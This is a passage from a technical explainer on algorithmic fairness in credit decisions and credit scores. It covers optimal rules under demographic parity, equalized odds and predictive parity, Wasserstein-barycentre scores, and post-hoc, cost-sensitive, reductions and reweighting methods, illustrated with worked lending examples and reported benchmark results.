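Any threshold in group 0 selects people who repay at least 80% of the time, so a bank that uses thresholds has to raise its standard for the majority and refuse many people who would probably repay. It makes fewer mistakes if it refuses the best applicants in group 0 instead. Zeng and colleagues prove that if the majority is large enough and a further technical condition holds, no optimal rule is a group threshold. They warn that predictive parity can then either harm the most qualified members of the minority or reduce accuracy.

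Celis and colleagues' method for such quotients, which fixes limits on each group's rate before multiplying out, shows where the reversed order comes from. If v is the highest repayment rate allowed among approved members of a group, the constraint becomes an average of f times η(x,a) − v within the group. With a suitably scaled multiplier, the bank approves when

2η(x,a) − 1 > λ(η(x,a) − v).

For λ below 2, this is an ordinary threshold. Above 2, the right-hand side grows faster with η than the left, and the bank approves people below a cut-off instead of above it. In the example, v is 0.7, and the bank refuses everyone in group 0 with a 90% chance of repaying only when λ exceeds 4.

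Celis and colleagues also cover several criteria at once, but they must then try every combination of ranges for the different rates, so the number of problems to solve grows exponentially with the number of criteria. With a slack of 0.01, one criterion needs at most 80 problems, while two need thousands.

Predictive parity and equalized odds can usually be combined only approximately. Suppose a bank satisfies equalized odds by approving 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would default, in both groups. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other would repay, the repayment rates among approved applicants are 86% and 73%, so predictive parity fails. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, aim for approximate demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity together when the group is known. They choose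 a pair of true and false positive rates for each group from the convex hull of its ROC curve, and achieve those rates by randomising between thresholds. A group's pair of rates and its overall repayment rate determine all three criteria, so the search involves only two numbers per group.

A mixture of thresholds approves more qualified members of a group at least as often as less qualified ones, so it cannot refuse the best half of group 0 while approving the rest. In the example above, a bank restricted to such mixtures would have to accept the higher error rate of 0.308.

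## Constraints on scores instead of decisions

Some systems output a score and leave the decision to someone else. A credit bureau, for instance, estimates each applicant's chance of repaying, and each lender that buys the score applies its own cut-off. The bureau has no approval rate to equalise, so a fairness constraint has to apply to the scores s(x), which lie between 0 and 1.

### Equal average scores

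The simplest constraint limits the gap between the groups' average scores. Wei, Ramamurthy and Calmon (2019) call this mean score parity in *Optimized Score Transformation for Fair Classification*. The gap is E[w(X)s(X)], where w(x) is the same fairness weight as under demographic parity, because a group's approval rate is the average of its members' approval probabilities, just as its mean score is the average of their scores.

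The loss is different. A common measure for scores is the squared error E[(Y−s(X))²], which equals E[(s(X)−η(X))²] plus a constant, so the best unconstrained score is η(x). With a price λ on the gap, the bureau minimises

E[(s(X)−η(X))²] + λE[w(X)s(X)].

It can again choose the score for each x separately. Setting the derivative 2(s(x)−η(x)) + λw(x) to zero gives

s(x) = η(x) − λw(x)/2,

and the bureau replaces any result below 0 by 0 and any result above 1 by 1. The attribute posterior now shifts the score itself, by the same amount as it shifted the threshold for decisions. A lender that approves everyone whose corrected score exceeds 1/2 therefore makes the same decisions as the demographic-parity rule at the same λ.

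| Type | w | Score at λ=0 | Score at λ=0.2 | Score at λ=0.34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 1.2 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| T2 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| T3 | −1.2 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| T4 | −0.8 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Gap in average scores | | 0.177 | 0.073 | 0 |
| Added squared error | | 0 | 0.010 | 0.030 |

The gap shrinks in proportion to λ, while the added error grows with λ², so closing half of the gap adds a quarter of the error that closing all of it would add. The optimal score also requires no randomization, because exactly one score minimizes the squared error at each x.

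If the bureau could use each person's group, the weight would be 2 or −2 for everyone. The bureau would lower every score in group 1 by 0.0885 and raise every score in group 0 by the same amount, which would add 0.008 to the squared error instead of 0.030.

Wei and his co-authors use log loss, which penalises confident mistakes much more heavily. Their optimal score solves

s(x) = η(x) − μ(x)s(x)(1−s(x)),

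where μ(x) is a multiplier times the fairness weight. The factor s(1−s) is small near 0 and 1, so confident scores move less and the bureau never has to clip them. On the four types the two losses give nearly the same scores when the gap is zero. But an applicant with a 98% chance of repaying and T1's weight would drop to 0.78 under squared error and only to 0.91 under log loss. For equalized odds, Wei and colleagues compare average scores separately among people with positive and negative outcomes, and μ(x) combines the two weights from the rule for decisions.

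A corrected score is no longer a probability of repayment. At λ=0.34, T3 applicants have a score of 0.65, but 45% of them repay. A lender that used this score to set interest rates would undercharge them.

Groups with equal average scores can also have different approval rates. With the scores in the last column, the lender approves half of each group at a cut-off of 0.5. At 0.62 it approves only T3, which is 10% of group 1 and 40% of group 0. At 0.4 it approves 85% of group 1 and 65% of group 0.

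### Equal distributions when the group is visible

To protect against every cut-off at once, the bureau has to give the scores the same distribution in both groups. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, found the score with the lowest squared error under this constraint when the bureau sees A. The bureau first finds the applicant's rank, the share of their own group with an η no higher than theirs. It then looks up the value of η at that rank in each group and averages the two values, weighted by the groups' shares of the population. If Q₁(u) and Q₀(u) are the values at rank u, the fair score is

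P(A=1)Q₁(u) + P(A=0)Q₀(u).

Suppose group 1 makes up 80% of applicants, and η is uniformly distributed from 0.4 to 1 in group 1 and from 0.2 to 0.6 in group 0.

| Rank within the group | η in group 1 | η in group 0 | Fair score for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| 75% | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.78 |

As with decisions, keeping the ranks within each group is optimal because swapping the scores of two members who were out of order would lower the squared error without changing the group's distribution. Once people at the same rank must share a score, the weighted average minimises their total squared error.

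The name comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another as efficiently as possible. The squared Wasserstein distance between two score distributions is the average squared difference between scores at the same rank. The barycentre is the distribution that minimises the weighted sum of squared distances to the groups' distributions, and the fair scores have this distribution. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (2026) extends the characterisation to other losses, including those for quantile and Poisson regression.

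In this example, matching only the averages adds 0.0144 to the squared error, and matching the whole distribution adds 0.0149. The difference is small because the two distributions differ much more in location than in spread.

Chzhen and colleagues illustrate the rule with salaries. Two candidates at the same rank in their groups receive the same pay, and they point out that this raises the pair's combined pay whenever the larger group has the higher market salary. This holds for one person from each group, but the employer's total payroll does not change. If the table showed salaries, four people from group 1 and one from group 0, all at their group medians, would earn a total of 3.2 both before and after the correction.

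Gaucher and colleagues prove that the fair score also gives the most accurate classifier with equal approval rates, if η has a continuous distribution over an interval in each group. This classifier approves everyone whose fair score is at least 1/2, which in the example is the top 75% of each group. The corresponding thresholds on η are 0.55 for group 1 and 0.30 for group 0. Their weighted average is 1/2, as the earlier formula for group thresholds requires.

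They also express the increase in the error rate as

E|η(X,A) − 1/2| − E|s(X,A) − 1/2|,

where s is the fair score. This is how much closer the correction brings the average score to a coin toss, and here it is 2.3 percentage points. The result extends to measures such as the F1 score, which balances the share of approved applicants who repay against the share of repayers who get approval. The lender still cuts the fair score at a single level, but the best level in the example is 0.39 instead of 0.5.

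### Allowing some distance between the distributions

Exact parity may add too much error, so *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (Wang, Zhang and Wong, 2026) sets a tolerance on the distance between the groups' score distributions. With two groups and squared error, the best scores keep the groups' weighted average at each rank and change only the gap between them. This change depends on how the bureau measures distance. The table applies a tolerance of 0.1 to the example above.

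| Quantity limited to 0.1 | Effect on the gaps | Gap at the lowest rank | At the median | At the highest rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Average gap | Subtracts the same amount at every rank, stopping at zero | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Root-mean-square gap | Multiplies every gap by the same factor | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Largest gap | Caps every gap at 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

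A limit on the average gap leaves the largest differences among the highest scores, which is a problem if lenders approve only the best applicants. Even the strictest of the three limits applies to scores, and a small gap in scores can produce a large gap in approval rates. For example, with every score gap capped at 0.1, a cut-off of 0.66 approves 50% of group 1 and 32% of group 0.

*Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri, 2026) instead matches only the tails of the distributions, since fairness concerns are often limited to part of the range. This suits a bureau whose clients all use high cut-offs.

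A penalty on unfairness can replace the tolerance. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, compare a penalty on the squared Wasserstein distance, which moves everyone's score part of the way toward parity, with one on total variation. Under total variation, bringing two scores closer together doesn't reduce the penalty unless they become equal. The optimal rule therefore merges scores where doing so adds little error and leaves the others unchanged. They associate the first penalty with egalitarian views of fairness and the second with securing equality for as many people as possible. In their experiments on law school grades and crime rates, the Wasserstein penalty gave the better trade-off between accuracy and fairness, even when they measured unfairness by total variation.

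### Equal distributions when the group is hidden

If the bureau does not see A, it cannot look up an applicant's rank within their group. Divol and Gaucher prove that the optimal score then depends on the inputs only through η(x) and the fairness weight w(x), which is the normalised difference between the attribute posteriors. The optimal score is unique under their continuity condition.

To find it, the bureau divides applicants into those with positive and those with negative weights. The scores satisfy parity exactly when they have the same distribution on both sides, counting each person in proportion to the size of their weight. The bureau can therefore pair applicants across the two sides and give both partners the same score. The best common score is the average of their two values of η, each weighted by 1/|w|, and the pair adds error in proportion to

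(η₁−η₂)²/(|w₁|+|w₂|).

An applicant with a large weight counts for more in the average, and so offsets several applicants with small weights of the opposite sign. Applicants with a weight of zero keep η(x) as their score.

When A is visible, everyone on one side has the same weight, and pairing by rank is optimal. When A is hidden, the best partner depends on both η and w, so no single ranking determines the pairing, and the solution has no closed form. Generali Lince and colleagues compute the pairing numerically as a standard transport problem, for exact parity and for both penalties.

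The four types are few enough to solve by hand. T2 and T3 have the closest outcome probabilities, but pairing them would leave T1 applicants to share a score with T4. The cheapest solution pairs T1 with T3 and T2 with T4:

| Type | η | Score with equal averages | Score with equal distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.625 |
| T2 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| T3 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.625 |
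| T4 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.38 |

Half of each group now has the higher score, so any cut-off a lender uses approves the same share of each group. This adds 0.0315 to the squared error, compared with 0.0301 for equal average scores. T3 applicants still overtake T2 applicants from their own group, as they did under the blind rule for decisions.

### One score for many cut-offs

A lender with cost threshold c could bypass the bureau's score and solve its own classification problem. Under exact parity, its threshold for η(x) would be c + κw(x), where κ is the multiplier that equalises the approval rates at that c. Divol and Gaucher ask whether a single score can reproduce these decisions for every c.

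A single score can give the optimal fair classifier at every cut-off only if these classifiers are nested, meaning that anyone a lender refuses at a lenient cut-off is also refused at a stricter one. Decisions based on a single score always have this property, since a person who falls below 0.5 also falls below 0.8. Divol and Gaucher prove that, under their continuity condition, nestedness is also sufficient. If the optimal fair classifiers are nested, each person's optimal fair score is the highest cut-off at which they are still approved, and cutting this score at c gives the optimal fair classifier for every c. If they are not nested, the optimal fair score gives a suboptimal classifier for at least one cut-off.

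The optimal classifiers are always nested when the bureau sees A. They are also nested in the four-type example, where the optimal fair decisions are to approve everyone when c is below 0.38, only T1 and T3 when c is between 0.38 and 0.625, and nobody when c is above 0.625. In one of Divol and Gaucher's examples, the same κ equalises the rates at every cut-off, so the optimal fair score is η(x) − κw(x), the same formula as for equal averages.

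Nestedness can fail because κ changes with c. If κ falls quickly as c rises, the threshold c + κw(x) can go down for someone with a large positive weight. The following population has the same structure as Divol and Gaucher's counterexample, with repayment probabilities in place of their more general outcomes. The groups are equally common.

| Type | Share of applicants | η | w | Decision at c=0.3 | At c=0.5 | At c=0.8 |
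|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 1/6 | 0.90 | 1.6 | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| N2 | 1/3 | 0.80 | 0.8 | Approve | Approve | Refuse |
| N3 | 1/6 | 0.90 | −1.6 | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| N4 | 1/3 | 0.10 | −0.8 | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |

Every lender wants to approve N3, which favours group 0, and must balance each N3 approval with either one N1 applicant or two N2 applicants. An approval is worth η − c to the lender. At c=0.5, two N2 applicants are worth 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 and one N1 applicant is worth 0.4, so the lender prefers N2. To approve N1 as well, it would have to accept two N4 applicants for each N1 applicant, and those two would lose it 0.8. At c=0.8, N2 applicants are worth nothing and an N1 applicant is worth 0.1, so the lender approves N1 instead of N2.

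An N1 applicant with a 90% chance of repaying therefore gets a loan from the strict lender but not from the more lenient one, although each lender follows its own optimal fair rule.

The bureau's best single score is 0.83 for N2 and N3 and 0.37 for N1 and N4. This score gives equal approval rates at every cut-off, and a lender with c=0.5 can use it to make its optimal fair decisions. A lender with c=0.8 approves N2 and N3 instead of N1 and N3, so its gain over refusing everybody is only half what it could be. Raising N1 above N2 would help this lender but hurt the other, so the bureau has to choose which lender to serve best. It could publish η(x) and w(x) separately and let each lender calculate its own rule, but lenders would then openly use a measure of probable group membership.

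Divol and Gaucher show how to construct many populations of either kind, but they do not measure how often real data are nested. A bureau with good estimates of η and w can check its own population by solving for the fair decisions at several cut-offs and looking for people who are refused at one cut-off but approved at a higher one.

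## Learning the rule from data

A real bank does not know η(x) or q(x), so it has to learn a decision rule from records of past applicants' inputs, groups and repayment. It can correct for fairness after training a model, during training, or beforehand by changing the data. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, all three approaches lead to the same rule. In practice, they differ in how often the bank has to retrain and in how they fail.

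### Correcting a trained model

The most direct method is to put estimates into the formula for the optimal rule, which statisticians call a plug-in method. Menon and Williamson do this with two logistic regressions, models in which the log-odds of an event are a weighted sum of the inputs. For a blind bank under demographic parity, the procedure takes past records and a tolerance δ, and runs as follows:

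1. Fit a logistic regression that predicts repayment from the inputs. Its output is the estimate of η(x).
2. Fit a second one that predicts group membership from the same inputs. Its output is the estimate of q(x).
3. For each λ on a grid, compute everyone's threshold from q(x) and group 1's share of applicants.
4. Measure the error rate and the gap at each λ on held-out records, which the bank did not use for fitting. Keep the most accurate rule whose gap is within δ.

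The procedure produces two fitted models and one number. If a regulator later tightens the tolerance from 10 points to 5, the bank repeats only the last two steps, which take seconds, without retraining either model.

Other criteria and settings call for other models, as Xian and Zhao set out:

| | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity or equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | One model of the outcome and one of the group | One model of every combination of group and outcome |
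| Aware | One model of the outcome that receives the group | The same |

Yang and colleagues suggest two ways to estimate the probability of each combination of group and outcome. One is to train a single model with one class per combination. The other is to multiply the probabilities from two simpler models, one that predicts the group from the inputs and one that predicts the outcome from the inputs and the group.

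Chen and colleagues replace the grid of λ values with a search over the held-out records. Their rule reverses decisions in order of bias score, so the bank only has to choose where to stop. With 5,000 held-out people, the method can try all 5,000 stopping points.

Under equalized odds, the bank has to choose a line across the two bias scores instead of a stopping point. The method takes a subsample of held-out people, draws the line through every pair of them, and keeps the most accurate line that meets the tolerance. A subsample of 600 gives about 180,000 lines, and one of 5,000 gives about 12.5 million. A version that needs less computation fixes a few directions for the line and searches only for the best position in each.

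The two models in this method do not have to be consistent or trained on the same data. A bank could buy its attribute model from another company. Chen and his co-authors tried one built on CLIP, a general-purpose image model.

Xian and Zhao point out that such a search takes exponentially longer as constraints are added. They solve a linear programme instead:

1. Split the records into two parts, and fit the outcome model and the group model on the first.
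2. Apply both models to the people in the second part.
3. Solve the linear programme for the best decisions on these people within the tolerance, using the predicted probabilities as if they were true. The prices from its dual are the multipliers.

The second part of the data doesn't need outcomes or, for a blind bank, group labels. A blind bank could therefore tune its rule on current applicants without asking for their group. The drawback is that it would then measure the gap on predicted groups, whereas Chen et al. measure it on recorded ones.

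### Training with a different cost for each applicant

A bank can also build the correction into training. If a false positive costs c and a false negative costs 1−c, the best rule has a threshold of c for everyone. Yang and colleagues give each applicant their own c, equal to the fair threshold at their inputs:

1. Estimate the probability of each combination of group and outcome, as for the plug-in rule.
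2. Choose λ and compute each past applicant's fair threshold t(x).
3. Train any classifier that accepts costs, charging t(x) for approving this person if they default and 1−t(x) for refusing them if they repay.

T2's threshold at λ = 0.2 is 0.58. Approving a T2 applicant then gives an average training loss of 0.58 × 0.44 = 0.255, and refusing one gives 0.42 × 0.56 = 0.235, so the model learns to refuse them. Training produces a single model that receives only the inputs. The bank needs the group model during training and can delete it afterwards.

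For an aware bank, the costs are the same for everyone in a group, and Zeng and colleagues use one pair of costs per group. If group 1's threshold is 0.6, a false positive in group 1 costs 0.6 and a false negative costs 0.4.

A strict constraint can push t(x) below 0 or above 1. One of the costs is then negative, and many training programs don't accept negative costs. The rule approves everyone whose threshold is below 0, so the bank can avoid their negative costs by treating them all as repayers in training.

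Each new λ requires retraining. To save time, Yang and his co-authors first run the plug-in rule, which needs no retraining, and then try only the values of λ that gave an acceptable gap under that rule.

### Updating the price and the classifier in turn

Unlike both of these methods, the reductions approach, which Alekh Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2018, doesn't need an estimate of the attribute posterior. It assigns a value to approving each past applicant, using their recorded group and outcome. Under demographic parity, the value is 1 for someone who repaid and −1 for someone who defaulted, minus λ/P(A=1) if they are in group 1 or plus λ/P(A=0) if they are in group 0. The bank then trains a blind classifier to maximize the total value of its approvals.

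At λ = 0.2 in the four-type example, the values and the make-up of T2 are:

| | Value of an approval | Share of T2 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1, repaid | 0.6 | 39.2% |
| Group 1, defaulted | −1.4 | 30.8% |
| Group 0, repaid | 1.4 | 16.8% |
| Group 0, defaulted | −0.6 | 13.2% |

The average value for T2 applicants is −0.04, so the classifier learns to refuse them. This average equals 2η(x) − 1 − λw(x), the quantity in the optimal rule. A blind classifier must treat all T2 applicants alike, so it averages over both groups, and the average depends on the attribute posterior even though nobody has estimated it.

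The method finds λ by alternating between training a classifier with the current λ and adjusting λ based on the classifier's fairness gap. One can describe this as a game in which one player picks the classifier and the other picks λ. The solution is the point where neither player gains by changing their choice.

Zhang and colleagues extend the approach to more than two classes. They use a weighted version of cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural networks, and add a constant to all the weights to keep them positive. In each round, they take some gradient steps on the network and then update each multiplier once. With a single positive λ, the update adds to λ a step size times the difference between the gap and the tolerance.

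Suppose the bank in the example uses a step size of 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.10, and finds the best classifier in every round. λ starts at zero and rises to 0.04, 0.08, 0.12, 0.13, 0.14 and 0.15. The gap is 0.50 in the first three rounds and 0.20 in the next three. After that, λ moves back and forth by 0.01, and the classifier approves T2 in one round and refuses it in the next.

No single round produces a classifier that meets the tolerance with the lowest possible error, so the output is a lottery over the classifiers from all the rounds. After many rounds, the lottery approves T2 about half the time, as the optimal rule does at this tolerance. A bank that cannot defend a lottery can fix λ at its average and train once more. Zhang and her co-authors describe this option but warn that it may lower accuracy or slightly exceed the tolerance.

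### Changing the data instead of the training

A bank may have training software that it can't modify. Zeng and colleagues ask which data would lead such software, with no fairness constraint, to learn the fair rule. Making the inputs and outcomes in the training data independent of the group is not enough, because the bank will apply the classifier to real applicants, whose inputs still differ between groups, and it can treat the groups differently again.

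They change only how common each combination of group and outcome is. If H is a group's fair threshold, they multiply the number of people in that group who repaid by 1−H and the number who defaulted by H. This multiplies the odds of repayment at every x in that group by (1−H)/H, so the new odds exceed 1 exactly when η(x,a) exceeds H. A classifier that predicts the more likely outcome in the new data therefore applies the threshold H to the old data.

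They prove this for a classifier that sees the group. Each group's numbers can then also be multiplied by any constant, because the classifier decides on the two groups separately. For a blind classifier under demographic parity, the same factors work if that constant is equal in both groups. At λ = 0.2 in the four-type example, the group thresholds are 0.7 and 0.3:

| | Share of the original data | Factor | Share of the new data |
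|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, repaid | 29.55% | 0.3 | 19.1% |
| Group 1, defaulted | 20.45% | 0.7 | 30.8% |
| Group 0, repaid | 20.70% | 0.7 | 31.2% |
| Group 0, defaulted | 29.30% | 0.3 | 18.9% |

In the new data, 71% of T1 applicants repay, 48% of T2, 57% of T3 and 26% of T4. An ordinary classifier trained on these data approves T1 and T3, as the optimal blind rule does.

The full algorithm picks a λ, estimates the factors, and drops or duplicates records until the shares are right. It then trains a classifier, measures the gap and adjusts λ by bisection. Every λ needs a new dataset and a new model, so retuning is about as slow as it is with costs. Duplicated records also add no information. If a combination of group and outcome is rare, the bank may train on many copies of a few people's records.

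### When the model is too simple

In the theory, the bank chooses the decision at each x separately. It can't do this with a model of limited flexibility, because changing the model's decision at one x also changes it at others. The theorems that justify training with costs all assume that the bank minimises over every possible classifier.

In the following example, a bank insists on a model that uses only one input, either U or V. Each is "high" for half of applicants.

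| U | V | Share of applicants | Chance of repaying | Chance of being in group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 25% | 100% | 80% |
| High | Low | 25% | 60% | 80% |
| Low | High | 25% | 40% | 20% |
| Low | Low | 25% | 0% | 20% |

Without a constraint, the bank picks U, which predicts repayment with an error rate of 20%, compared with 30% for V. But U also reveals the group, and approving people with a high U leaves a gap of 60 percentage points between the groups' approval rates. If the bank now requires equal approval rates and may only correct the model it has, it must approve people with high and low U equally often, which means it approves at random and has an error rate of 50%. A bank that imposes the constraint while it chooses the model picks V instead, which has no gap and an error rate of 30%.

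A bank that used both inputs could also reach 30% by correcting a trained model, since approving everyone with a high V is the optimal fair rule here. Correction fails with only one input because the first round of training has already discarded the input the fair rule needs.

Blake Woodworth and colleagues proved in 2017 that corrections made after training can fall short in this way. Xian and Zhao reply that such cases seem to be rare in real data. They cite a large 2024 empirical study by André Cruz and Moritz Hardt, in which correcting a trained model often gave the better trade-off.

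Training with a constraint can also be limited by the shape of the model's decision boundary. Menon and Williamson's rule subtracts a multiple of one logistic curve from another, which can make the boundary between approval and refusal curved. A single logistic regression trained with costs has a straight boundary, so it may be unable to reproduce the rule from which those costs were derived.

### A trade-off that can be adjusted after training

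In the newest of these experiments, *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) try to match the accuracy of constrained training without retraining for each tolerance. Their method covers demographic parity for a classifier that takes the group as an input, so its final step applies the usual pair of group thresholds.

Sakata and Fukuchi start with what happens when a bank loosens an exact constraint. Each threshold moves back towards 1/2, and the people whose probabilities it crosses get their unconstrained decisions back. They prove that each of these changes adds |2η−1| to the expected number of correct decisions, the same amount as in Menon and Williamson's formula for the accuracy lost to a constraint. The bank gains most from a small loosening if many people are close to the zero-gap thresholds. These people's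 decisions change first, and their outcomes are the most predictable among those whose decisions can change.

The method therefore trains one network to transform the inputs and another to predict the outcome from the transformed inputs. The first network's loss combines prediction error with a penalty for people whose scores lie between 1/2 and their group's zero-gap threshold but far from that threshold. After training, the bank can choose thresholds for any tolerance.

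Transforming the inputs could not help if the true probabilities were known, since group thresholds on η(x,a) are already optimal and the transformation adds no information. Any benefit has to come from the imperfections of trained networks.

The method was tested on two sets of face photographs, CelebA and UTKFace, and on the census data and COMPAS, with five runs each. Each method's combinations of accuracy and fairness gap are plotted on a graph, and its score is the area they cover, measured from the corner with the worst accuracy and gap. A higher score is better.

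| Dataset | Group thresholds on an ordinary model | Group thresholds on the transformed inputs | Better of two methods that retrain for each setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.726 | 0.820 | 0.773 |
| UTKFace | 0.820 | 0.858 | 0.888 |
| Census income | 0.785 | 0.801 | 0.755 |
| COMPAS | 0.760 | 0.816 | 0.841 |

The new method beat ordinary thresholds on all four datasets and the retrained methods on two. The improvement is clear on CelebA, but on the census data it is less than half the standard deviation between runs, and on COMPAS the runs varied even more. YOTO, a competing method that uses a single network with the desired trade-off as an input, had the lowest score on all four datasets.

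This score depends only on a method's best points, so Sakata and Fukuchi also measured the area from the best corner, where lower is better. The new method came first on all four datasets by this measure, although it nearly tied with ordinary thresholds on the census data (0.251 and 0.253). The retrained method that had won on UTKFace and COMPAS did worse because some of its settings gave poor results. The new method does not yet cover equalized odds or more than two groups.

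### More than two classes

Zhang and colleagues, also in June 2026, evaluated blind methods on the census data and on three tasks with at least four classes each, drawn from Brazilian school exams (ENEM), American incomes (ACSIncome) and CelebA. They trained on 60% of each dataset and tested on the rest. They compared their reductions method with four other methods that intervene during training, and their plug-in method with three that correct a trained model, including Xian and Zhao's. They report better trade-offs for both of their methods, with a larger advantage for the reductions method.

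They also combined the two methods on ENEM and ACSIncome. They trained under the constraint until the gap fell to a set level, such as 10 or 5 percentage points for demographic parity, and then corrected the outputs. The combination generally performed between the two methods on their own, so a bank gains little by running both.

On the census data, imposing equalized odds sometimes raised accuracy, which Zhang and her co-authors attribute to the removal of bias in the model. The unconstrained model must therefore have been some distance from the frontier, which is plausible because they used logistic regression for this dataset.

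### Adult and COMPAS

In the AAAI 2026 version of their paper, Yang and colleagues compared their two algorithms with Chen and colleagues' bias scores, Xian and Zhao's linear programme and the reductions approach. The data were the Adult census dataset, which covers 48,842 people, and COMPAS, which covers 5,278. They first used sex as the sensitive attribute for Adult and race for COMPAS, then the four combinations of race and sex for both.

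In most cases their algorithms had the best trade-off between accuracy and the demographic-parity gap, especially when the classifier was blind. Cost-sensitive training often did better than the plug-in rule, most clearly on COMPAS. The underlying models were logistic regressions for a single attribute on COMPAS and boosted decision trees, which are much more flexible, on Adult. This fits the idea that correction after training suffers most when the model is simple, but the datasets also differ in size, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

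Xian and Zhao got the opposite result on larger problems. Their tests included 1.66 million income records and a task of sorting short biographies into 28 occupations. They report that their linear programme reduced disparities more effectively than existing methods, including ones that intervene during training, and that its advantage was greatest on the larger tasks.

Yang and colleagues also tested criteria that none of the competing methods supported. In the predictive equality test on Adult, the unconstrained model had an accuracy of 87.2%, and its false positive rates differed by 5.8 percentage points between groups. Their algorithms reduced the difference to below 1 point at an accuracy of about 86.1%.

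### Face photographs in 2024

Chen and colleagues provide an earlier baseline on CelebA, a dataset of about 200,000 face photographs that people have labelled with attributes such as "attractive" or "big nose". They trained an image network to predict each combination of label and group, then applied the bias-score method for equalized odds. The table gives accuracy and then the larger of the two gaps, in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

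| Label (sensitive attribute) | No constraint | Target of 5 points | Target of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive (sex) | 81.9%, 23.8 | 80.1%, 2.2 | 79.3%, 4.0 |
| Attractive (age) | 82.0%, 24.7 | 78.2%, 6.6 | 76.9%, 2.0 |
| Big nose (sex) | 84.1%, 44.9 | 83.3%, 4.3 | 83.2%, 1.7 |
| Big nose (age) | 84.5%, 21.0 | 84.2%, 4.1 | 83.6%, 2.4 |
| Bags under eyes (sex) | 85.2%, 19.0 | 84.7%, 5.6 | 83.1%, 1.7 |
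| Bags under eyes (age) | 85.6%, 13.7 | 85.1%, 5.4 | 83.6%, 1.8 |

Most of the gap closes with a small loss of accuracy. Closing the largest initial gap, 44.9 points, lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, one of the smallest losses. Closing a gap about half that size, for attractiveness and age, lowered it by 5.1 points.

The method missed the 1-point target on all six tasks. For attractiveness and sex, the 1-point target gave a larger gap and lower accuracy than the 5-point target. The method picks the most accurate rule that meets the target on the held-out photographs. That rule tends to only just meet the target, and its gap differs somewhat on new photographs. A bank with a legal limit on the gap should therefore aim below the limit and check the result on fresh data.

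Hardt and colleagues' method, which uses group membership, reached an accuracy of only 71.7% for attractiveness and sex, with a gap of 3.8 points. Their method requires exact parity, whereas the bias-score method can allow a gap within a set tolerance, so this result doesn't show that using group membership is a disadvantage.

### Where blind methods fall behind

The ranking changed on COMPAS, where the bias-score method had a worse trade-off under demographic parity than a method by Ray Jiang and colleagues that uses each person's recorded race. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dataset. They had 3,166 records for training, which they considered too few to estimate both the outcome and the group reliably. They had another 1,056 for choosing the cut-off, and with so few, the gaps on the test data were well away from the targets. A method that uses the recorded group still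 has to estimate the outcome, but it avoids errors in estimating the group.

Yang and colleagues found that blind versions of all the fair methods trailed the aware versions by more on COMPAS than on Adult, and they too think COMPAS's smaller size is the likely reason. Some of this gap would remain even with unlimited data, and how much depends on how well the inputs reveal the group. COMPAS and Adult differ in this as well as in size, so comparing them can't show how much of the gap more data would remove.

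## What errors in the estimated attribute posterior do

A bank with limited data has only an estimate of q(x). The same error in that estimate can be harmless when the bank uses the estimate to decide whose threshold to move, but serious when the bank uses it to measure whether the gap is within tolerance.

### Moving people and measuring the gap

Suppose the bank's group model is too cautious. In the four-type example, it puts every estimate halfway between the true posterior and 0.5.

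| Type | True q | Estimated q | True w | Estimated w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| T2 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| T3 | 0.20 | 0.35 | −1.2 | −0.6 |
| T4 | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.8 | −0.4 |

Every estimated weight is half the true one, but the rule uses only the product λw(x), so doubling λ gives every applicant the correct threshold. The bank can find this value without knowing that its model is too cautious. If it has recorded groups for some held-out applicants, it raises λ until the gap between those groups is within tolerance. The search ends at the doubled value, so the bank loses no accuracy.

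Without recorded groups, the bank has to measure the gap with the estimated weights as well. For the unconstrained rule, the measured gap is then (0.6+0.4)/4 = 0.25, while the true gap is 0.50. With a tolerance of 0.10, the bank approves T3, measures a gap of exactly 0.10 and stops, but the true gap is 0.20. With a tolerance of 0.25 or more, it makes no correction. By contrast, an overconfident group model makes the gap look larger than it is, so the bank gives up more accuracy than the tolerance requires.

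Chen and colleagues choose their cut-off using recorded groups, so they can use a badly scaled attribute model without misjudging the fairness gap. Xian and Zhao's linear programme uses predicted groups, so the same scaling error can make the estimated gap wrong.

Shrinking is harmless only if the bank compares each estimate with the average estimate, rather than with group 1's true share of applicants. Suppose that share is 10% and the model again moves every posterior halfway to 0.5. Someone with a true posterior of 0.05 gets an estimate of 0.275. If the bank compares this with the true share of 10%, it treats the person as more likely than average to be in group 1 and moves their threshold in the wrong direction. If it compares 0.275 with the average estimate, which is 0.30, it correctly treats them as slightly less likely than average to be in group 1. Xian and Zhao's algorithm avoids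 this mistake because it calculates each group's share from the model's own estimates.

### Estimates that put people in the wrong order

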